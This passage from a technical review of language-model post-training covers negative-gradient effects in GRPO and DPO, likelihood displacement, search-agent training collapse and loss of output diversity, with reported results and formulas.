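| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

On MATH, training on mistakes alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO, without lowering pass@256. Entropy stayed close to that of the untrained model. When the model trained only on correct responses, entropy dropped quickly and pass@256 fell on all three benchmarks. The AIME 2025 differences are less impressive than they look, because the test has only 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

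Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in its non-reasoning mode, in which it answers without a long stretch of reasoning first. Training on mistakes raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and the 94.5% that the model reaches in its reasoning mode. Training on correct responses brought no improvement. The model evidently had the ability already, and suppressing its errors was enough to bring it out.

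This fits their explanation that the lost probability goes to other responses that were already likely. If so, the method should work well only in models whose next most likely responses are good.

Tang and colleagues found this dependence on the model. They compared both one-sided versions with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses correct and wrong responses together. Training on mistakes alone matched DAPO's pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which had extra training in mathematics. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model, rewards fluctuated without steadily improving, and the output eventually became garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to probability moving continually from likely tokens to all the others, including irrelevant ones. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, both kinds of one-sided training did damage.

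Training Qwen3-8B-Base on correct responses alone caused a different problem. The reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model began guessing answers without working them out.

Training can therefore be unstable even when the push on each error fades, because new errors can replace the old ones. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. If every response in a group is wrong, pushing them all down does not indicate where the probability should go, and the model may produce new kinds of failure that training then has to suppress. GRPO skips such groups, but training only on mistakes includes them. Xu and colleagues multiply each group's downward pushes by the share of its responses that passed the check, so a group with only failures gets no weight. This worked better than two versions without the weighting.

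They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from CodeContests, using a few public tests as the checker. The gains were mostly in variety:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Weighted training on mistakes | 26.9 | 67.0 |

With 512 attempts, GRPO did worse than the untrained model. But about a fifth of the untrained model's programs that passed the public tests were wrong, so GRPO was partly rewarding errors, which put it at a disadvantage it would not have with a reliable checker. GRPO was far ahead on a single attempt, and Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on mistakes nearly matched GRPO at pass@1 did not carry over.

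For most purposes, it seems worth raising the probability of correct responses to some extent. Zhu and colleagues gave correct responses a tenth of their usual weight and scored 76.6% at pass@1 on MATH, matching PPO, while losing only 0.2 points at pass@256. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-7B-Math by giving correct responses half their usual weight relative to wrong ones.

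### What the downward push does alongside the upward one

When training pushes some responses up and others down, the downward push seems to play a different role. Wang and colleagues applied endpoint probing to PPO runs that trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B to give preferred answers, and to a GRPO run that trained Gemma4-E4B to call external software functions.

In all three, the downward push worked against the model's final answers and nearly cancelled the upward push towards them. In PPO the downward push was slightly stronger, and in GRPO the total stayed around zero. In DPO, by contrast, the combined update pointed towards the final answers throughout.

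Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward push keeps the model exploring by preventing it from settling too early on the responses that currently score well. They acknowledge that the probing scores can't show whether this exploration finds better answers. Gradient entanglement is a simpler explanation. The wrong samples come from the same model as the final answers and probably share much of their wording, so entanglement alone would lower the probability of the final answers when training pushes down the wrong samples. Both explanations could be true.

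### Correct answers that barely gain

Entanglement should also affect the correct responses in a GRPO group. To measure this, Deng, Ren and colleagues took questions where a model's eight responses included both correct and wrong ones. They applied a single GRPO update for one question, recorded the average change in the log-probability of its correct responses, and reset the model before the next question. They then repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero.

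Deng and colleagues use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the log-probability of a correct response falls, or rises only slightly, although the training objective improves. With DeepSeek-1.5B on competition problems, the correct responses became less likely for a substantial share of the questions. With Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, many correct responses became only slightly more likely. Without the downward pushes, the gains were much larger, in many cases several times as large.

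The wrong responses to the worst-affected questions were often nearly right. Some contained mostly sound reasoning, and others reached the correct answer but put it in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in a wrong response the same negative advantage, so it also lowers the probability of the correct steps, which the correct responses share. The paper's theoretical analysis leads to a measure much like the CHES score, extended from a pair of responses to a whole group.

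Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide further support with *ResRL*, a method that weakens the penalty on tokens in wrong responses if their hidden embeddings resemble those of tokens in correct ones. They compared it with Zhu and colleagues' method, which pushes wrong responses down at full strength and correct ones up at reduced strength. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher with ResRL, at 48.6% against 47.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, 57.0% against 52.1% for the 4B model and 64.7% against 61.9% for the 8B model. ResRL also changes the reward to discourage long answers, so protecting shared content may not account for all of the gain.

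A small gain for the correct responses isn't necessarily bad for the model. In the one-update test, the correct responses to some questions gained more probability with the downward pushes than without them. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fully, leaving out the downward pushes lowered its average score by 1.3%. Zhu and colleagues' runs on correct responses alone also show that sampled answers can gain probability too quickly, at the expense of other ways to solve the same problem.

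### The collapse of search agents

The damage is much clearer in search agents, which are models trained to query a search engine, read the results, possibly search again, and then answer. GRPO training of these agents often collapses. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trace this to the same displacement.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on questions from the NQ dataset, the log-probability of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the log-probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients became enormous and training collapsed. Near the end, a single update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

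Their analysis identifies two conditions under which wrong responses can drag correct ones down:

- **The wrong responses are unlikely.** The model's prediction error is then large at each token, which makes the downward push stronger.
- **The wrong responses resemble the correct ones.** Their hidden embeddings are similar, so the push carries over.

Search agents tend to meet both conditions. The search results are text that the model did not write, and reading them makes its next words less certain. Each further round of searching lowered the probability of the model's responses. Wrong responses also often begin with a good query. By step 140, about 60% of them opened with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response did. GRPO lowered the probability of that query because the final answer was wrong.

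Once the model starts to lose confidence, the loss reinforces itself, because the responses it samples have lower probabilities, which strengthens the downward pushes. The self-limiting argument doesn't rule this out. Unlikely responses are rarely sampled when the model has likelier ones to choose from, but when its probability is spread over a vast number of responses, every sample is an unlikely one.

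Entropy surged before the collapse, and the model began to produce random tokens. Squeezing would have lowered entropy by concentrating the probability. Repeatedly pushing down the opening queries explains the surge more easily, because those queries had been likely, and lowering the probability of a likely output flattens the distribution.

Deng, Li and colleagues tested whether the falling log-probabilities caused the collapse by adding a penalty that applies only when part of a response becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Training then remained stable, and average scores on seven benchmarks were 45% higher than with plain GRPO for the 3B model and 37% higher for a 7B model. The gains are this large partly because collapsed runs perform so badly, but they do support the causal claim. PPO is comparatively stable on the same task, so on-policy training need not lead to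 collapse.

### Correct approaches that disappear

When a model learns from its own samples, training stops pushing a response down once the model no longer samples it. This also means that a correct approach the model stops sampling gets no upward push to bring it back.

In theory, the best possible model under the RLHF objective keeps two equally good answers in their original ratio. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) show in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* how chance can upset that ratio. They simulated GRPO on a list of 300 possible responses containing two correct approaches, which had equal rewards and began with equal probabilities. In a small group of samples, one approach will happen to come up more often. Training then makes that approach more likely, so it comes up more often in later groups too. The imbalance was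 generally worse with smaller groups.

They then ran 900 simulations with different group sizes, KL penalties and starting probabilities. In 832 of them, one approach became so rare within 1,000 steps that it appeared less than once per group on average. The approach recovered over the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those 832 simulations.

The upward pushes alone are enough to cause this loss. Raising the logits of the sampled correct answers takes probability from everything else, including correct answers that were not sampled. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unsampled correct answer can become less likely while the total probability of answering correctly goes up.

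They also calculate how often a group is at risk. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a sampled response is correct, and let $\tau$ be the chance that it uses a particular rare but correct approach. A group of $N$ responses contains both correct and wrong answers, and so changes the model, but misses the rare approach with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

If $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this comes to 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. Small groups often contain only correct or only wrong answers, in which case they have no effect, while large ones usually include the rare approach. The risk is greatest for the sizes in between, which many developers use to save computation. In experiments with language models, groups of 8 gave better pass@1 than groups of 2 but worse pass@256. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 8, giving less weight to prompts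 that the model already mostly solves raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

Li and colleagues looked for the same loss in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They counted a correct solution from the starting model as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold, and found severe forgetting after GRPO. Replaying stored solutions whenever they became less likely reduced forgetting to between 0% and 4%. But a tenfold fall is a drop of only 2.3 in log-probability, and slight changes in the model's wording could cause that in a solution of several hundred tokens. Average pass@8 rose slightly after GRPO in both models, so the forgetting had not yet reduced the share of problems they could solve in eight attempts.

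Longer training runs may carry more risk. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report that accuracy in Qwen and Phi models improved for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The drop occurred with GRPO and four related methods, two of which penalized moving away from the reference model. They argue that training had concentrated on one way of solving problems until the models could no longer reach the others.

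Their explanation uses the same gradient inner products as gradient entanglement. Correct solutions that used the same method had strongly aligned gradients, while solutions that used different methods had weakly or negatively aligned gradients. Rewarding one solution therefore strengthens its method and does little for other methods, or even weakens them. They proved that a single method comes to dominate, but only under particular assumptions about learning rates and response lengths. Training remained stable when they prompted the model to try several methods and balanced the progress of each. The search agents failed in the opposite way, as probability spread over more and more responses, so late collapse in reinforcement learning probably has more than one cause.

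## Can the fall be prevented, and does preventing it help?

Developers can prevent or greatly reduce the fall in the chosen responses' probability by changing the loss function, the training pairs or the optimiser. But keeping that probability higher often doesn't improve the model's answers, and many of these changes slow the growth of the margin.

### Rebalancing the two pushes

Most changes to the loss work in the same way. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that any loss computed from the two log-probabilities changes the parameters in the direction

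$$d_c\, g_c - d_r\, g_r$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are again the two responses' gradients, and $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the weights of the two pushes. The model and the data determine the gradients, so the choice of loss affects only the two weights.

If the two gradients have a positive inner product, a small step keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected one from rising only when

$$\frac{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}$$

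Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example with $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (2, 1)$, it runs from 2 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses lose probability. With $d_c = 2.25$ and $d_r = 1$, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.25 and the rejected one falls by 0.5. The margin then grows by 0.75, compared with 2 under DPO.

The table shows how several losses set this ratio. $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model, so the margin $m$ is $\Delta_c - \Delta_r$. The developer chooses $\lambda$ and $f$.

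| Method | Loss for one pair | Ratio $d_c/d_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r))$ | 1 |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta_c)))$ | $1+\lambda$ if $\Delta_c < 0$, otherwise 1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)) - \lambda\,\ell_c$ | Above 1, and grows with the margin |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_c - f\Delta_r))$, with $0 < f < 1$ | $1/f$ |
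| DIL-BCE | $-\log\sigma(\Delta_c) - \log\sigma(-\Delta_r)$ | $\sigma(-\Delta_c)/\sigma(\Delta_r)$ |

DPO-Positive is identical to DPO until the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Its penalty then strengthens the upward push on the chosen response. In the example, $\lambda = 1.25$ would bring the ratio into the band. A much larger $\lambda$ would raise it above the band, and both responses would become more likely until the chosen one returned to its reference level.

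Adding an SFT term is a common alternative. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 both used one, partly to preserve the responses' format. DPO's pushes weaken as the margin grows, but the SFT push does not, so the ratio keeps rising. Chen and colleagues found that CPO, a contrastive loss with an SFT term and no reference model, often reached or exceeded the top of the band, and both responses then gained probability.

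Pushing down the rejected responses is still useful. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that SFT on the chosen solutions to reasoning problems raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones. DPO with an SFT term raised the log-probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, instead weakens the downward push by multiplying the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a factor $f$ below 1. Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by 100. The ordinary DPO loss does not change, because the margin stays the same. With $f = 0.95$, the quantity that replaces the margin drops by 5, so the loss increases. With $f = 1.05$, that quantity would rise by 5 and the loss would decrease. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B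 with $f = 1.05$, it soon produced unreadable text.

DPO-Shift provably involves a trade-off between the chosen response's probability and the margin. Compared with a DPO step, a small DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$, and the margin by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2)$. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. Lowering $f$ therefore usually makes the chosen response more likely than it would be under DPO, but makes the margin smaller. Setting $f$ to 0.9 or 0.95 raised the chosen probabilities while leaving the share of pairs with a positive margin almost unchanged.

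*ACPO* adjusts this factor during training. It keeps the full downward push until the margin reaches a target that depends on the lengths of the two responses, then weakens the push as the margin grows. In models that take both images and text, this stopped the decline in the chosen responses' implicit reward and generally improved scores on hallucination tests.

Disentangled objectives such as DIL-BCE drop the shared margin and give each response its own loss. The downward push fades once the rejected response has become unlikely relative to the reference model, regardless of what has happened to the chosen one. If the rejected log-probability has fallen by 2 and the chosen one has not moved, the weight is 0.12 on the rejected response and 0.50 on the chosen one. But separate losses do not guarantee that the ratio stays within the band. It left the band when Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B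 with DDRO, another disentangled objective.

The paper's method, reward calibration, can be added to any of these losses. It estimates the lengths of the two gradients from the output layer and rescales the pushes so that $d_c/d_r$ equals $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. With this change, the chosen responses kept their probability more often in models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters.

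The effect on benchmark scores was usually small. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration changed the average score on six tests by between −0.05 and +1.33 points, depending on the loss. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, the average rose from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated run looks abnormal. Its scores on three of the tests were identical to those of a DDRO run that solved no mathematics problems, and two of these scores were close to chance. Yet it solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, about as many as the calibrated model. A faulty run or evaluation seems a more likely explanation for the low average than ordinary displacement.

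### Changing the penalty behind DPO

Pipano and colleagues start from the penalty in the RLHF objective. They replace the KL divergence with a more general measure called an f-divergence:

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $f$ is a function that the developer chooses, unrelated to DPO-Shift's factor. The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t \log t$.

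The DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset. The penalty for each of those responses depends on $t \log t$, where $t$ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. This is lowest at $t = 1/e$, so the penalty is smallest when a response has about 37% of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that the best model under that objective gives every response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward.

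To resist displacement, $f$ must therefore have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above, though nobody has proved that this condition is sufficient. The slope of $f$ must also go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, or the method no longer yields a usable loss like DPO's.

Their example is $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$ and gives a loss called SquaredPO:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\Delta_c}{t_c} - \beta\,\frac{\Delta_r}{t_r}\right)$$

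SquaredPO is DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, which doubles whenever that response's probability halves. Pipano and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. The chosen responses still lost probability on average, but much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

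They attribute the improvement to the growing $\beta$, which should pull a falling chosen response back towards its reference probability. The formula suggests another reason: SquaredPO can reach a low loss after much smaller changes in probability than DPO. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in these experiments, a rejected response at 1% of its reference probability contributes 4.6 to the quantity inside $\sigma$, compared with 0.046 under DPO. Lowering both responses' probabilities can still reduce the loss. For example, if the chosen response is at half its reference probability and the rejected one is at a quarter, halving both reduces the loss.

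### Changing the pairs

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, running SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO slowed the rise of the top tokens. It can also improve the model's answers. The table shows how often two judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model whose SFT used only the chosen responses.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
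| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the extra SFT made the answers slightly worse, as one would expect from training on rejected responses. The extra SFT helped most after four epochs of DPO, which is longer than most developers train. After two epochs, Claude's evaluations showed almost no difference between the models.

Sampling pairs from the model itself is another way to limit squeezing. In online DPO, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the current model generates new pairs throughout training and a reward model ranks them. But two samples from one model can be very similar, which was the problem in the refusal experiment.

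Developers can remove pairs whose responses are too alike, as Razin and colleagues did with the CHES score, or train on them differently. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings. Training with DPO on 5,000 pairs with small gaps gave worse results than training on 5,000 with large gaps. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then SFT to the chosen responses in the other 7,387 pairs. It beat DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models.

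The MixDPO paper links the trouble with pairs that have similar ratings to displacement, but a small rating gap does not mean the answers themselves are similar. Two very different answers can be equally good, and the preference label on such a pair may be little better than chance. MixDPO's gains could therefore come partly from avoiding unreliable comparisons.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* uses a likelihood gap to pick out difficult pairs and avoids computing a preference gradient on them. Its method, ComPO, tries many small random changes to the output layer, checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. Unlike in DPO, a change that makes both responses less likely does not count as a success. ComPO improved length-adjusted win rates in several model families.

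### Changing the optimiser

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes how the parameters are updated but keeps the same loss and data. Before each update, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small changes to the parameters do not raise the loss much.

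Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, study its effect in the simplified setting that Ren and Sutherland used for the squeezing effect, where training changes only the final matrix. A downward push there makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and a suitable SAM correction slows that growth. Their version, logits-SAM, moves only the output layer $W$ before computing the gradient:

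$$W' = W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}\|}$$

Here $\rho$ sets the size of the move. The method adds only 2–3% to training time. When Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B with it, the probability of the chosen responses rose, and the probability of the model's most likely responses stopped rising.

For Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM raised DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 84.2% to 89.6% on Reddit summaries and from 70.5% to 72.3% on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF gain depended on the choice of $\rho$. Luo and colleagues tried three values for their main results, and two of them gave lower win rates against the SFT model than plain DPO did.

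They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT:

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on CHES-filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Combining DPO with logits-SAM looks promising, but the test was mild. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts by less than 4 points, whereas Razin and colleagues saw the same model's refusal rate drop to 54.8%. The refusal rates on test prompts are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests there were 65 test prompts. If so, the model trained with logits-SAM refused only three more of them than the model trained with plain DPO.

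### Does a higher chosen probability make a better model?

To test this, Shi and colleagues trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC-HF's, with six settings for each. During training they tracked the log-probability of chosen responses in validation data. They also used a reward model to estimate how often the trained model's answers would beat those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

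The best models usually had a mid-range chosen log-probability and a mid-range gap between chosen and rejected responses. A quadratic curve fitted the relation between chosen log-probability and estimated win rate with about 25% less error than a straight line. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps went with declining win rates after 1,000 steps.

These comparisons are correlational, since the runs differed in their settings as well as in their probabilities. Shi and colleagues came closer to a causal test by adding an SFT term to DPO and varying its strength. The win rate barely changed when the term had little effect on the log-probability of the chosen responses, but the answers could get worse when the term raised it.

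Some fall in probability may therefore be useful, but only up to a point. In the DPO and IPO runs, answer quality often began to decline when the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens began to fall after rising. Shi and colleagues suggest using that reversal as a signal to stop training.

DPO-Shift had a similar result. With $f = 0.95$, the chosen test responses had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO, so the geometric mean of their token probabilities was 0.22 instead of 0.05. But scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, did not improve. Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 out of 10, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with either method. The lowest value of $f$, 0.5, protects the chosen responses most strongly and gave the lowest scores of any setting, 6.12 and 6.15.

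Other settings did beat DPO. Yang and colleagues tried 16 with each model, and 7 beat it with Llama and 3 with Qwen. They also cite the lower perplexity as evidence of a better model, but perplexity only restates the chosen responses' log-probability. In another comparison that favoured DPO-Shift, the judge saw the dataset's own answer and gave credit for resembling it, which also favours a model that stays close to the dataset's answers.

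Answers can improve even while the log-probability of the chosen response falls. *AIPO* (2024) reports that performance improved over repeated rounds of preference training although the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Its final method still adds an SFT term, because rapid changes in the model's outputs might make training unstable. Im and colleagues found that the fall is concentrated in a few outlier tokens, which may explain why performance can improve despite it.

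Preventing the fall is more useful when training goes on too long. Pipano and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the model before training:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the deterioration, but it never did much better than the starting model. After one epoch DPO was slightly ahead of SquaredPO, although its chosen responses had lost more probability. That lead was not statistically significant, and Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO. Stopping DPO after one epoch would also have avoided the deterioration.

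### When preventing the fall matters

The evidence is different for tasks with few right answers. In Shi and colleagues' runs, models that gave the chosen responses higher log-probabilities did better on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A GPT-4o judge that allowed for differences in wording found the same trend. When a factual answer loses probability, most of the alternatives are wrong, whereas an open-ended request has many good answers that the model can shift between without harm.

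Results in mathematics give some support to the same idea. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions to GSM8K problems, especially after SFT on those solutions. The version with an SFT term used the same pairs in its first round and did better. Its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over several rounds, though both the SFT term and the repeated rounds contributed to that gain. The search agents in the previous section give more direct evidence, because training stayed stable once a penalty limited the fall in their responses' log-probability.

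A problem with one right answer can have many correct solutions, so a fall in the probability of one solution does no harm if other correct solutions become more likely. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the best scores came from pairs whose chosen solutions lost a little log-probability. Training needs to preserve the total probability of answering correctly, and the log-probability of a single chosen solution is a poor measure of that total.

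Preventing the fall also matters when the two responses in a pair are nearly alike, such as two refusals, although in the refusal experiment removing such pairs worked better than adding an SFT term. Developers can detect harm more directly by measuring the share of sampled answers that are correct, or the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, than by tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses.

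## Do the outputs become less varied?

After SFT and preference training, models usually give less varied responses than the pretrained models they started from. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) includes three stories that one model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye,". The stories are worded differently but have nearly the same plot, in which a woman named Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and her partner tries to work out why she is gone.

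The negative gradient could cause the loss of variety, since the squeezing effect concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. But variety also falls during SFT, which has no negative gradient, and the RLHF objective itself favours a narrow distribution.

### Wording, meaning and correct solutions

To measure variety, researchers sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use separate measures for different properties:

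| What varies | Measure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Number of distinct words and short phrases, adjusted for length | Higher means more varied |
| Meaning | Average cosine distance between embeddings of the responses | 0 means the same, 1 means unrelated |
| Meaning | Vendi score, computed from the same embeddings | The effective number of different responses |
| Logic | A classifier's judgement of whether responses imply or contradict each other | 0 means they imply each other, above 1 means they contradict |
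| Correct solutions | Average cosine distance among the correct responses only | Same as for meaning |

The embeddings come from a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector. If 16 responses form two groups of eight, and responses are identical within a group but unrelated between groups, the Vendi score is 2.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. After post-training, one Olmo 3 model wrote short stories with a richer vocabulary but more similar content. Its wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity (the average cosine distance) fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

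### Why the objective concentrates probability

In the formula behind DPO, the best possible model under the RLHF objective gives each response its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, this means

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gives responses $a$ and $b$ the same probability, and $a$ has a reward 0.5 higher than $b$. The ideal model then gives $a$ about 148 times the probability of $b$, because $e^5 \approx 148$. A reward gap of 1 would make the ratio about 22,000. Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability, especially when $\beta$ is small.

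If both responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 10% and another 0.1%, the first is still 100 times as likely as the second under the ideal model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings such as a small $\beta$ or equal rewards for all correct answers, the objective causes diversity collapse by construction, whichever algorithm optimises it. With equal rewards, "collapse" is a strong word for what the formula implies. The ideal model drops the wrong answers but keeps the correct ones in the same proportions as before, so the correct answers become neither more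 nor less varied. Real training can make them less varied, for example through the chance losses in small GRPO groups described earlier.

By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response that the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Both conclusions follow from the mathematics, but the earlier one matters more in practice, because a user who samples 16 responses is very unlikely to see one that has become 22,000 times rarer than the competing response.

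The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues is to change the rewards. Setting the ratio above to 1 shows how much extra reward a good but unlikely response $b$ needs to become as likely as an equally good response $a$:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

For the two correct solutions, with $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer one needs an extra 0.46 of reward. Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) adds such bonuses to good responses during training. It increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

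*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. An outcome with twice the reward then becomes about twice as likely, rather than exponentially more likely. *MaD-RL* (2026) lets developers specify how often each category of response should appear, and trains the model towards that distribution.

The formula describes the distribution training should end at, whatever method is used. A method that only raised the probability of good responses would reach the same narrow distribution if it optimised the objective perfectly, so the outputs would become somewhat less varied even if training never pushed a response down.

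### A taste for typical text

If equally good responses kept their old proportions, a model should still tell many kinds of story. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not because human raters prefer familiar text. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text, which they call typicality bias. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal model gives

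$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution. With an exponent of 2, a response that was 3 times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes 9 times as likely.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The response with the higher likelihood under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Some of this preference may not be a bias, because typical text might also be clearer or better organised, which a correctness rating would not capture.

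The estimates also can't go directly into the formula, because they use log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the log-probabilities of two equally good responses differ by 0.2 per token, then with $\alpha = 0.57$ per token and $\beta = 0.1$, the bias roughly triples the probability of the more typical one relative to the other. This effect is modest, but it would grow quickly with a smaller $\beta$.

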